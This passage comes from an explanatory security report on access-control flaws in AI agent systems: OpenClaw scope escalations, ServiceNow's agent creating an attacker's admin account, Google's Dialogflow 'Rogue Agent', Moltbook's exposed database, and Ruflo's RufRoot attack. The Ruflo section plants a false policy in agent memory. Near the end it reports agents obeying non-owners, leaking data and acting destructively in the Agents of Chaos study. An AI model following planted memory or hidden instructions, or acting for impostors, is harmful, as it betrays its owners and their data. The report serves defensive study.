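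An agent is an unusually flexible deputy because the caller can ask for anything in plain language and the model picks the tool. The attack needed no prompt injection, since a caller with write scope is supposed to give the agent instructions. The model might have refused a suspicious request, but a request for a nightly job looks ordinary, and the model cannot reliably determine the caller's scopes unless the runtime enforces them.

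### Scopes granted because the caller asked for them

A program that connects to the gateway and requests scopes can also present a device identity with a public key and a signature, as the example in OpenClaw's protocol documentation shows. The signature proves that the device holds the matching private key, but not that the owner has approved the device. The owner gives that approval through pairing.

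According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), a client that had the gateway's shared token or password in OpenClaw versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 could present a new, self-signed device identity and receive the admin scope before anyone had approved the device (CVE-2026-32042). Version 2026.2.25, which also fixed ClawJacked, requires pairing for these connections, apart from some existing exceptions for the control page.

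Other clients connect without a device identity. According to Averlon's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8*, the gateway let some of them keep any scopes they declared if they presented the shared token or password. Since version 2026.3.12, the gateway has removed scopes from these connections unless it can tie the scopes to a device or to the control page.

That repair apparently missed connections through a trusted proxy, which logs people in and passes their identity to the gateway. In CVE-2026-41404, someone with an ordinary account behind the proxy could connect with a program other than the control page, declare the admin scope and keep it. OSV's *GHSA-g374-mggx-p6xc* (2026) attributes the flaw to an "incomplete scope-clearing fix" and lists 2026.3.31 as the first repaired version.

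The control page was later found to have the same problem. OffSeq's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* reports that, behind a trusted proxy, the gateway accepted a control-page connection's declared scopes before checking them against an approved device. Version 2026.5.18 fixes this. The developers had been fixing the same mistake, trusting the caller's list of scopes, separately for each type of connection.

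### Scopes raised on reconnection

The owner approves a paired device only for particular scopes. CVE-2026-35625 let a paired device on the gateway's own machine raise those scopes by reconnecting.

Suppose the owner has approved a status display for the read scope, and the display reconnects with the gateway's shared token and requests admin. Up to version 2026.3.24, the gateway approved this request automatically, another result of its trust in local connections. According to OSV's *GHSA-fqw4-mph7-2vr8* (2026), the caller could then run code on a connected device.

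Version 2026.3.25 requires explicit approval before a device gains wider scopes. It also fixes a related flaw in which operators without admin rights could claim them when a backend program reconnected, as OSV's *CVE-2026-35663* (2026) reports.

The current rules also restrict who can approve an upgrade. Someone with the pairing scope can approve devices, but they can't give operator scopes to a device unless they have those scopes themselves. Otherwise, they could approve a second device as an administrator and use that one.

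### Plugin routes with a built-in scope

OpenClaw plugins can add their own web addresses to the gateway and leave the login check to the gateway. After authenticating a request, the gateway gives the plugin's code a set of scopes to use while handling that request.

Before version 2026.3.25, that set included admin regardless of the caller's own scopes, according to OSV's *GHSA-qm2m-28pf-hgjw* (2026). This flaw, CVE-2026-35669, made the plugin another confused deputy. A caller would gain little from a plugin that only returned a weather forecast, but could gain administrator powers from one that passed requests to other gateway functions.

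The repair was meant to preserve the caller's limits, but a smaller version of the flaw remained until version 2026.4.8. In CVE-2026-42429, a request through a trusted proxy that declared only the read scope could still receive the write scope. The developers may have replaced a built-in admin scope with a built-in write scope. Plugin routes still default to the write scope when a request specifies no scopes, although a person's assigned role can now reduce that access.

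### A command that took another route

The last flaw involved commands that OpenClaw users can type as chat messages, such as `/config` or `/allowlist`. A gateway client needs the approvals or admin scope to run the sensitive ones.

A conversation can inherit a delivery route to an outside service. If it began on Telegram, for example, replies may go to Telegram even when the next message comes from a program connected to the gateway. Corgea's *Scoped chat.send route inheritance could bypass admin command scope gates* explains that OpenClaw could treat a command sent into such a conversation as though it had come from the outside service. The message still carried the program's scopes, but OpenClaw ran the command even if those scopes were too low. A program with only the write scope could therefore change plugins, settings or the list of approved senders.

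It could also answer approval requests. On a gateway where a person must approve shell commands, a program could presumably have asked the agent to run one and then approved it itself.

GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) dates this advisory to 2 July 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-35674* (2026) shows that a CVE record had been public since 29 May. Version 2026.5.18 contains the fix. Owners who could not upgrade were advised not to give write tokens to programs that could send commands into such conversations, unless they trusted those programs with administrator powers.

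| Flaw | Starting scope | Scope gained | Cause | First safe version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-32051 | Write | Use of owner-only tools | Agent run did not enforce the caller's limits | 2026.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-32042 | Shared token or password, with no approved device | Admin | Gateway granted the requested scopes before pairing | 2026.2.25 |
| CVE-2026-41404 | Login through a trusted proxy | Admin | Gateway kept scopes that the client had declared | 2026.3.31 |
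| CVE-2026-35625 | Read | Admin | Gateway approved a local reconnection silently | 2026.3.25 |
| CVE-2026-35669 | Any that could reach the plugin | Admin | Plugin route had a built-in admin scope | 2026.3.25 |
| CVE-2026-42429 | Read | Write | Plugin route widened the declared scope | 2026.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-35674 | Write | Commands that require approvals or admin | Gateway command treated as an outside message | 2026.5.18 |

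### Whether scopes are a security boundary

OpenClaw supports one operator per gateway, or one team whose members trust each other. In its current policy, OpenClaw describes operator access as "a trusted control-plane role, not a per-user tenant role". Scopes are meant to prevent mistakes among trusted people, so someone who exceeds them has not necessarily crossed a boundary the project promised to defend.

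The developers close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. In an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, they asked reporters to state explicitly that their findings did not depend on such users and to explain why the findings were in scope. They also mentioned the volume of AI-generated scanner findings the project was receiving.

Researchers answered this argument in two advisories about the `/allowlist` command, which changes who may message the agent. OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a caller with write scope who tries to change the list directly. The gateway rejects the request with an error identifying the missing admin scope, but the same caller could make the change by sending `/allowlist` as a chat message. The comparable `/config` and `/plugins` commands already required admin, so the advisory argues that the code showed `/allowlist` changes were meant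 to require it too.

GitLab's entry likewise describes the flaw as "a missing check on an existing one". OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.3.24, so they evidently accepted that the check belonged there.

The earlier policy also excluded less than its general statements suggest. It excluded reports about scopes for certain HTTP functions, where anyone with the shared token or password has full operator access by design. It had no such exclusion for the WebSocket connections and chat commands involved in most of these flaws.

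OpenClaw has since added features that make the single-operator position harder to defend. An owner can now assign roles that limit each person's scopes and force a guest's work to run in a separate sandbox. The documentation lists precautions to take before admitting "people you do not trust with the Gateway host". It still recommends separate gateways for hostile users, but an owner could reasonably conclude that one gateway can safely serve partly trusted guests.

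### Scores that do not match the two sides

The project's advisories do not consistently score scope flaws lower than the CVE records do, as they would if the project simply played these flaws down. For the self-approved device, the project's advisory gives 5.3 and OSV's *CVE-2026-32042* (2026) gives 8.7. But for the silent upgrade on reconnection, the project gives 9.4 and OSV's *CVE-2026-35625* (2026) gives 8.5. The project's score is higher partly because it counts harm to other systems, such as connected devices.

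The project also gave the trusted-proxy flaw a higher score, 8.6, compared with 7.7 in OSV's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high because the proxy identifies individual callers, so the gateway had a basis for giving them different rights.

The single-operator policy does not explain the scores well. Under that policy, anyone with the shared token or password already counts as trusted, which would explain the low score for CVE-2026-32042. But the earlier flaw in connections without a device identity also let someone with that secret gain admin powers, and Averlon lists its score as 10.

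### Testing both positions on CVE-2026-32051

The project's position is fairly strong for a default installation, where OpenClaw runs shell commands on the host without asking for approval and anyone who can instruct an agent can use its tools. A caller with write scope could therefore ask the agent to edit the gateway's settings file through the shell. Access to the scheduler would make an attack more convenient but give the caller little additional power.

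OSV's *CVE-2026-32051* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.7, with high ratings for harm to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings describe what a caller could do after exploiting the flaw, but the same caller could already do much of this on a default gateway.

The researchers' argument is stronger where the owner has sandboxed the agent or removed its shell. The write scope then gives callers no obvious way to reach the host's settings, and the flaw could provide one. The project's advisory limits the flaw to installations with scoped tokens, whose owners had chosen to restrict their callers, and describes the result as actions "beyond intended write scope".

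OpenClaw's earlier policy supports the researchers on this point. It permitted non-owners to use ordinary tools but treated their status as relevant to owner-only tools. CVE-2026-32051 removed that distinction, so it broke the project's own rule.

The flaw also does not require a hostile operator. In the office example, the owner and the dashboard's author may both be trustworthy, but the dashboard might forward a customer's email that contains hidden instructions. If the model followed them, the owner-only rule should have limited the damage. Someone who stole the dashboard's token could exploit the flaw directly.

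CVE-2026-32051 was therefore an authorization flaw even under the single-operator policy, but its severity score fits a restricted gateway better than a default one. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32051* includes a CISA assessment that records no exploitation and a "total" technical impact, meaning a successful attacker could gain full control of the software.

Owners should treat a write token as access to everything the agent's tools can reach. OpenClaw now offers a narrower scope, `operator.sessions.write`, for colleagues who only need access to their own conversations. This scope does not let them use tools across the whole gateway.

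## Hosted platforms: ServiceNow, Google and Moltbook

The owner of an OpenClaw gateway has to install every fix. Many organisations avoid that work by using agents on a hosted platform, where another company runs the servers, installs the updates and writes most of the access checks. These checks have failed in much the same ways as those in OpenClaw and Langflow.

### ServiceNow: one secret for every customer

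ServiceNow sells an online platform that large organisations use for internal services such as IT support. An employee might use it to order a laptop or report a fault. Each customer has its own copy, called an instance, with its own users and data. ServiceNow hosts instances, but some customers run their own.

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, handles requests through fixed workflows called topics. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so the platform has to establish which outside program is sending a message and which employee wrote it.

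According to AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, the outside program presented a fixed secret that worked like a password. ServiceNow then matched the person writing to a user account, a step called auto-linking, and treated the rest of the conversation as that user's.

ServiceNow later added connections through which outside AI agents could talk to agents on its platform. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, found two faults in these connections. They used the same secret in every customer's instance, and the linking step required only the email address of an existing user. In outline, the check worked like this:

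```
if request.secret != SHARED_SECRET:
    return reject(request)
user = find_user(request.email)
run_conversation(request, user)
```

The secret showed at most that a request came from a permitted program, not who made it, so anyone who had the secret could make requests under any name. Local programs could similarly claim to be the owner on OpenClaw's MCP server.

Each fault made the other worse. Because all customers shared one secret, an outsider who learned it could write to any instance where these connections were active and pass as any user whose email address they knew. Without a linked account, a person with the secret remained an anonymous outsider. If each customer had had its own secret, an attacker who knew an administrator's email address would still have needed to steal that customer's secret. Multi-factor authentication and single sign-on did not help, because they protected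 the normal login, which the attacker never used.

### From impersonation to an administrator account

According to AppOmni, impersonation alone did limited harm. An attacker could message a human support worker in an administrator's name, perhaps asking for an account for a new contractor. But the replies went to a fixed address not controlled by the attacker, who therefore could not hold a conversation.

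The platform's AI agents gave the attacker much more power. ServiceNow had a separate entrance for requests from outside agents, and it required a ServiceNow account. Costello found that this entrance converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue. An attacker without an account could write a request in that format and send it through the Virtual Agent entrance, which did not require one. The request only had to name the internal topic that starts AI agents.

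A user with the necessary permissions could use any active agent in this way, even if administrators had not deployed it to a chat channel. Administrators generally believed that deployment was required. An attacker posing as an administrator had the necessary permissions.

ServiceNow supplied example agents with the application. One of them, the Record management AI agent, had a tool that could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles as records, so the tool could create those too. Costello impersonated an administrator and asked the agent to create a user and give it the admin role. The example agent and the admin role had the same internal IDs in every instance, so an attacker could reuse the request against other customers.

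The tool ran in a supervised mode, in which the agent asks for confirmation before it makes a change. This did not stop the attack, because the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the attacker. Costello could not see the questions but waited a few seconds and sent an approval. After two approvals, the agent had created the new administrator account. Costello set a password for it through the usual "forgot password" page and logged in.

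The new account would have remained after ServiceNow changed the secret. The agent let an attacker who could only send messages use the administrator's existing rights. Unlike the confused deputies in OpenClaw, it gave the caller no rights beyond those of the apparent user.

Costello argues that requiring single sign-on would not have blocked the attack, because an attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins or to create a web address that exposed data without a login. The published demonstration covers only the new account, so these variants are plausible but unproven.

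### A repair in one week and a public record in January

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers. It changed the secrets and removed the Record management agent. The official record of CVE-2025-12420 followed on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix, with a severity score of 9.3.

In that record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow confirms that someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow does not mention the shared secret, the email addresses or the example agent there, so the explanation of the cause comes from AppOmni.

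The two also differ on whether hosted customers had to act. AppOmni says they did not. But the ServiceNow advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* says the company updated "the majority of hosted instances" on 30 October. The CVE record adds that ServiceNow supplied updates to self-hosted customers, partners and hosted customers with "unique configurations". Some hosted customers may therefore have had to install the update themselves. The fixed versions are Now Assist AI Agents 5.1.18 and 5.2.19, and Virtual Agent API 3.15.2 and 4.0.4.

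AppOmni calls the changed secrets and the removed agent "point-in-time fixes". Its report does not establish whether each customer now has a different secret or whether the linking step requires more than an email address. Customers can also recreate the problem by building their own powerful agent and connecting it to a chat service with weak account linking.

AppOmni therefore advises customers to require a second login factor when the platform links an outside person to an account. This requires both a changed setting and a separate script that carries out the extra check. A customer who changes only the setting could be left without the check, like the PraisonAI owners whose API key had no effect. AppOmni also recommends reviewing new agents before they go into use and switching off unused ones, since an attacker could use an active agent even if nobody had deployed it.

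According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. CISA's assessment in the CVE record, dated 14 January 2026, also lists exploitation as "none". An attacker's requests would have run under a real user's identity, making them harder to recognise, but an unexplained administrator account would have been a visible trace.

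AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far but doesn't explain how it ranked it. Its report does show that the flaw is serious, because an outsider could use it to become an administrator.

### Google: from one agent to others in the project

Dialogflow CX is Google's cloud service for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Customers keep agents and other cloud resources in groups called projects. Developers write an agent's instructions in a Playbook. A Playbook can include Code Blocks, which are short pieces of Python that might check an order number or look up a delivery.

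*Rogue Agent* (7 July 2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes how someone with permission to edit one agent could take control of others. The attack required only the `dialogflow.playbooks.update` permission, which a customer can grant for a whole project or for one agent. Because a Playbook can contain Code Blocks, this permission also lets its holder run Python on Google's servers, although it appears to cover only a chatbot's content.

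Google intended developers to run Python in Code Blocks, as Langflow's developers did on their servers. The flaw was that all agents using Code Blocks within a project ran them in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could not see inside. Varonis found that a Code Block could overwrite the file that prepared and ran Code Blocks for all of these agents.

Suppose an insurer has one agent that gives opening hours and another that handles claims, and a contractor is allowed to edit only the first. The contractor adds a Code Block that replaces the shared file with an altered copy. The next time the claims agent runs a Code Block while talking to a customer, the altered file runs too. It can read the conversation, send it to an outside server and make the agent reply with text the contractor wrote, such as a request to confirm a password.

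The contractor can then restore the original Code Block, so the insurer's staff see nothing unusual in the Dialogflow console while the altered file keeps running. Despite its name, the "Rogue Agent" attack planted code underneath the existing agents rather than adding a new one.

Google's permission check worked correctly in this example, since the contractor never edited the claims agent. The limits on the process that ran the code failed to contain the damage.

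Varonis reported two other weaknesses in the same environment. Code Blocks could contact any internet address, even if the customer used VPC Service Controls, a Google feature meant to keep data inside a defined boundary. They could also obtain an access token for a Google-managed account, although that account had few rights.

The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack required a malicious insider or a stolen developer account. Varonis explains that only agents with Code Blocks ran the altered file, although in places it describes control over every agent in the project. Varonis tested the attack in its own Google environment and does not report reaching another customer's project.

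### What Google disclosed about the repair

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. A Google Cloud spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), said the company had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue and knew of no customer compromise, and that customers did not need to take any action.

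Neither the spokesperson's statement nor Varonis's report explains what Google changed, so customers cannot tell which kind of fix it made. Google may have made the shared file read-only, which would block this particular attack. Or it may have given each agent a separate environment, which would also contain other attacks by one agent's code on other agents.

Customers did not have to install anything, but Varonis says that it and Google both recommend checking for suspicious Playbook changes that could indicate past misuse. Google's logs did not record the replacement of the shared file, but the audit log could record the Playbook edit that made it possible. Customers can look there for edits by unusual users, from unfamiliar addresses or at odd times. Error messages from failed requests may also reveal malicious code. Inspecting the current Code Blocks would miss an attacker who had restored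 the originals.

Varonis and Google both say they know of no exploitation before the fix. The gap in the logs weakens this evidence, but widespread abuse is less likely because an attack required an insider or a stolen account.

The flaw has no CVE number. Two other Dialogflow CX flaws that let users with limited rights gain power over a project do have one:

- NIST's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* describes how developers who could edit webhooks (addresses that an agent calls for outside data) could raise their rights from one agent to the project. Google fixed this in February 2025, but the public entry appeared only in December.
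- Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) covers CVE-2026-4764, a missing authorization check on imported Playbooks that could let a user take over the project. Google fixed it on 15 March 2026, and the entry appeared on 11 June.

A customer who followed only CVE records would have learned of these two flaws months after they were fixed and would not have learned of Rogue Agent at all.

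### Moltbook: a public key and no row rules

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of which run on OpenClaw. It stores the agents' accounts and issues the API keys they use to log in, but it does not run the agents itself. It opened on 28 January 2026 and became famous within days for posts in which agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of the site's code.

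The site kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. Websites built on Supabase often let a visitor's browser contact the database directly, so their pages contain a database key that anyone can read. This is safe if the developer has set up row-level security, which determines which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. For example, a rule for the table of agents might let owners read only the rows for their own agents.

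Moltbook lacked these rules. Anyone who copied the key from the site's pages could read and change the whole database without logging in. The cloud-security company Wiz found the key within minutes of browsing the site, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. It counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including:

- 1.5 million API keys belonging to agents
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents

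A stranger with an agent's API key could post and send messages as that agent. Some of the private messages contained unencrypted keys for other services, such as OpenAI's, which exposed accounts outside Moltbook too.

The 1.5 million keys belonged to the agents of about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, and a simple program could create unlimited agents, so the number of keys is a poor measure of how many people the flaw affected.

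The figure of 35,000 email addresses is also hard to reconcile with Wiz's details. One table held information on more than 17,000 owners, and another held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a future product. Together these could give more than 46,000 addresses, so the lower figure makes sense only if many of the owners' rows had no address or the two tables overlapped.

### Closing the database in three hours

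Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29, protected the tables of agents and owners. A second, at 00:13, protected the private messages. Visitors could still change public posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44, and Wiz then found more open tables, including the one with the sign-up addresses. The last fix came at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

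Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, but Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes because the earlier rounds left some data exposed. OpenClaw's developers had the same problem when they fixed one entry point at a time.

The ability to change posts was especially risky because Moltbook's readers were agents. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a popular post, and any agent that followed them could have harmed its user outside Moltbook, even if the agent's own runtime had no access-control flaw.

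Any keys copied before the database was closed remained valid afterwards. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and returned on 3 February, after resetting every agent's login token. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. The reset could not cancel the OpenAI keys in private messages, which their owners had to replace separately.

Wiz's report is the main account of the repair. Wiz says the Moltbook team worked with it and thanked it for the report. Schlicht did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters story carried by CTech. In March 2026, Meta agreed to buy the site.

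### Did anyone use the stolen keys?

Wiz and the news outlet 404 Media are the only outsiders known to have changed content on Moltbook through the flaw, both as a test. 404 Media, which published the first press report of the exposure, learned of the flaw from Jamieson O'Reilly. He had found it independently of Wiz and had earlier reported OpenClaw's proxy flaw. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), 404 Media changed O'Reilly's Moltbook account with permission.

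The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* goes further and says people exploited the site's weaknesses to stage some of its viral posts. Li's study gives some evidence that people were behind the posts, but none that they used stolen keys.

Li examined the time between each agent's posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a schedule, so regular intervals suggest an agent is running by itself, while irregular ones suggest a person is prompting it. Of six viral phenomena Li traced, four began with accounts that posted irregularly, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

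An owner could produce the same irregular pattern without anyone else's key, by telling their own agent what to post or by posting under its name directly. Li's timings therefore cannot distinguish an impostor from an owner, and the number of agents that strangers impersonated remains unknown.

### What changes when a vendor runs the software

| | ServiceNow | Google Dialogflow CX | Moltbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
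| What an attacker needed | The shared secret and a user's email address | Permission to edit one agent with Code Blocks | The key in the site's public pages |
| What the flaw exposed | Any instance with the affected connections active | Other agents with Code Blocks in the same project | Every account on the site |
| Time from report to repair | 7 days for most hosted instances | About 7 months | Just under 3 hours |
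| Misuse | No known cases | No known cases | Tests confirmed, other use unclear |

A vendor can fix the systems it hosts without waiting for each customer to act. ServiceNow updated most of its hosted instances on one day, while self-hosted customers had to upgrade themselves. Moltbook cancelled every agent's key at once. Langflow's developers, by contrast, had to leave each owner to deal with old settings files and login tokens.

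Customers gain from this only if the vendor acts quickly. Google took about five months to issue its first fix. A customer who knew about the flaw during that time could have removed Code Blocks or restricted who could edit Playbooks, but could not have protected the shared file. The owner of a Langflow server has more options before a fix is available, such as blocking the vulnerable function at a reverse proxy.

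How far an attack spreads on a hosted platform depends on what its customers share. A flaw in self-hosted software also affects many owners, but an attacker normally has to find each server and deal with its own settings and secrets. ServiceNow removed one of those obstacles by using the same secret everywhere. On Moltbook, a single database held everyone's data, so an attacker needed to break in only once. Google's customers were better separated, because the shared environment served one project.

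Outsiders can check a repair more easily when the code is public, as researchers did with OpenClaw. Dialogflow's customers must rely on Google's statement that the repair is complete. ServiceNow lets customers see some of its code but hides the rest, so Costello had to infer what several hidden functions did.

Keeping code private can help customers for a time. Langflow's source code is public, so attackers could read its fix for public flows before the first recorded attack. ServiceNow repaired most hosted instances 74 days before the public CVE record appeared. That delay protected self-hosted customers less, because they received the update in October and anyone with both versions could have compared them.

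Evidence of misuse is also harder to gather on a hosted platform. Sysdig ran Langflow as a decoy, but nobody outside Google could do the same with the Code Block environment. The finding of no known exploitation therefore rests mainly on Google's records, and Google has not said what they cover.

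## Ruflo and the reasons agents widen the damage

Ruflo is an open-source agent runtime that users install on their own servers. It coordinates groups of agents, called swarms, for the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. By July 2026 it had more than 67,000 stars on GitHub. Before version 3.16.3, its standard Docker setup let anyone who could reach the server use the agents' tools without a login. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has the maximum severity score of 10.

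### One bridge to every tool

A server called the MCP bridge carries out all of Ruflo's tool calls. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, the bridge offers 233 tools for shell access, databases, stored memory and managing other agents.

Owners commonly install Ruflo by downloading it, adding their keys for model providers and starting it with Docker Compose, a program that launches several containers from one settings file. Ruflo's file opened the bridge on 0.0.0.0, and the bridge did not require a token from callers. The file also opened the MongoDB database that held users' conversations. In *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, an article for the security-testing company Synack, Mote points out that firewalls and network settings still determined whether an outsider could reach the bridge or the database.

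NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) gives the flaw three weakness labels: missing authentication, command injection, and loose rules about which websites may contact the server. Missing authentication describes the main problem best. Command injection usually means an attacker inserts a command into a function meant for something else, but Ruflo's shell tool existed to run commands.

### What Noma Labs demonstrated

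Noma Labs, the research team of the security company Noma, found the flaw and named it RufRoot. It installed Ruflo with default settings on a rented Amazon server and automated an attack, according to Callahan (2026), in *RufRoot*, an article on a news site that appears to use AI writers. The attack had eight steps:

1. List the available tools.
2. Run a shell command in the bridge's container.
3. Copy the owner's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenRouter from the environment variables.
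4. Use those keys to start a swarm under the attacker's control.
5. Write a false entry into the agents' memory.
6. Copy users' conversations from the database.
7. Install a backdoor for later visits.
8. Delete the traces.

SecurityWeek lists the same abuses. It adds that commands ran as `node`, an ordinary user account in the container, and that attackers needed no other flaw to reach the keys and data from that account.

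Ruflo had a list of forbidden shell commands. According to Callahan, the software checked it only when Ruflo's autopilot feature made the call, so the list did not restrict a stranger who contacted the bridge directly.

There is no known case of a real attack. The official record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), includes a CISA assessment from 9 July that lists exploitation as "none", but that was 20 days before Noma published its full account. Action1, which sells patching software, also reports no verified exploitation in *CVE-2026-59726*.

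### A repair that left the memory unchanged

Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). In version 3.16.3, the bridge listens on loopback by default and fails closed if the owner tries to open it to the network without setting a token. The shell tool stays off until the owner enables it. MongoDB requires a login, and the container's files are read-only. The developers also added automated tests to stop later versions from restoring the old defaults.

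The bridge now accepts browser requests only from listed websites. Moving it to loopback would not have been enough to keep out malicious web pages, as ClawJacked showed.

None of these changes removes what an attacker has already written into the agents' memory. Ruflo stores patterns from earlier work in AgentDB, and these influence what the agents produce later. Noma planted a false company policy there, telling the agents to include an attacker's web address in every deployment script (a program that installs software on servers). It presented the policy as a requirement of SOC 2, an auditing standard for data protection.

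Suppose an attacker plants this policy on Monday and the owner upgrades on Tuesday. The upgrade replaces Ruflo's program files but keeps AgentDB, since owners want their agents to remember earlier work. On Wednesday, a developer asks for a deployment script. The false policy influences the model's answer, and the script contacts the attacker's address when the developer runs it. The new login does not prevent this, because the developer is allowed to use the system and the attacker no longer needs access.

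Mote quotes Ruflo's own guidance that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning". Owners whose bridge was exposed therefore need to search AgentDB for false entries, as well as replace their model keys, check MongoDB for tampering and rebuild the containers. Mote notes that the system may have summarised a malicious entry, copied it or merged it into another, so owners may never be sure they have found them all.

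The demonstration is stronger evidence that an attacker could write to the memory than that agents would reliably follow what the attacker wrote there. Callahan does not report how many of the later scripts contained the attacker's address.

### The same missing login on an ordinary website

Suppose a restaurant's booking website has an administration page with no login. A stranger could read customers' names and phone numbers, cancel bookings and change the opening hours. But the stranger could use only the functions the site's developers had written, and would normally need a second flaw to run a command on the server.

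Agent runtimes often include a command shell because agents use one in their normal work. If the login is missing, an attacker may not need anything else to run commands. On Ruflo, one request was enough to run a command.

The booking site might also hold a key for a payment service, which its administration page could use to issue refunds without displaying the key. A runtime tends to hold more keys, since each connected service needs one, and a shell or file tool can often read them. Like the secrets on Langflow servers, a copied key still works after the repair until the owner replaces it. Attackers on a Ruflo server could also have spent the owner's money without copying the keys, by starting agents on that server.

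Websites run scheduled jobs too, such as a nightly reminder to the next day's guests. A stranger on the administration page might change the reminder's wording or switch it off, but could not turn it into a different program. An agent's scheduler accepts almost any task someone can describe. A job like the nightly file transfer in the OpenClaw dashboard example would continue after the owner fixed the login, because the runtime starts it without a new request from the stranger. The administrator account that ServiceNow's agent created would also have remained after the fix.

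False data on the booking site can also cause harm after a repair. If the stranger changes the restaurant's address, guests will go to the wrong place until someone notices. But the site only displays the address, while an agent may use a remembered sentence to decide which commands to run or whom to email, even in tasks largely unrelated to the sentence's original subject.

Intruders are also easier to spot on a server with a narrow job. If the booking site starts running shell commands and contacting unfamiliar machines, its administrator has good reason to investigate, but an agent may do both every day. In the penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues, a development team's monitoring, built for ordinary applications, did not flag the testers' activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

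Investigators may later struggle to reconstruct what happened. The IBM team found that the logs did not always include the agents' internal steps, such as the reasoning before a command and the result that came back. If only the command is logged, investigators can see what the agent did but not whose instruction led to it.

### Whether a model would refuse a stranger

In Ruflo, a stranger's tool calls went directly to the bridge without passing through a model, so no model could have refused them. In runtimes that let strangers talk to the agent, the model might notice a suspicious request and refuse it.

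*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) tested how agents behave in that situation. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes the study as red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with autonomous agents that had persistent memory, email, chat, files and a shell.

The study documents 11 cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their systems and accepted false identities. Unsafe behaviour also spread from one agent to another.

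Kodathala classifies seven of the 11 cases as failures of identity or authorization, in which the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something no authorized person had requested. Two more involved exhausted resources (an endless loop and full storage). In another, an owner requested a destructive action that the owner was allowed to take. The last resulted from a model provider's content restrictions. Case studies like these show that the failures happen, but not how often.

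Kodathala then measured refusals by 15 models in eight scenarios adapted from the study. Each model had access to dangerous tools and faced each scenario five times. It failed a scenario if it made the dangerous tool call even once.

| Model | Scenarios refused, out of eight |
| --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 |
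| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 |

The other models that completed the test refused between four and six scenarios. Price did not reliably predict refusals, since Opus 4.8 cost the most to run and refused only half the scenarios.

Counting a model as failing if it fails once in five attempts makes the models look worse than a single attempt would, but it is reasonable when an attacker can try again. Models did better in another of Kodathala's experiments, which reconstructed the original cases and ran them on six models. In the seven cases about identity or authorization, the models made the dangerous call in six of the 42 model-case combinations.

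The amount of surrounding text can also affect whether a model follows a hidden instruction. Kodathala hid an instruction to send data to an outsider in the middle of a harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) long, but attempted to send the data at about 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini refused at every length.

Fable 5's result shows that a model can refuse all of these particular attacks, and later models may do so more often. But better judgment does not supply missing information. Suppose Ben asks the household agent to forward a bank statement and adds that Ana has approved it. Whether the request is harmless or a theft depends on whether Ana did approve it, and the wording is the same either way. A separate content filter had this difficulty in Kodathala's tests, flagging only four of the eight attacks as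 unsafe because they were ordinary-looking requests from people who had no right to make them.

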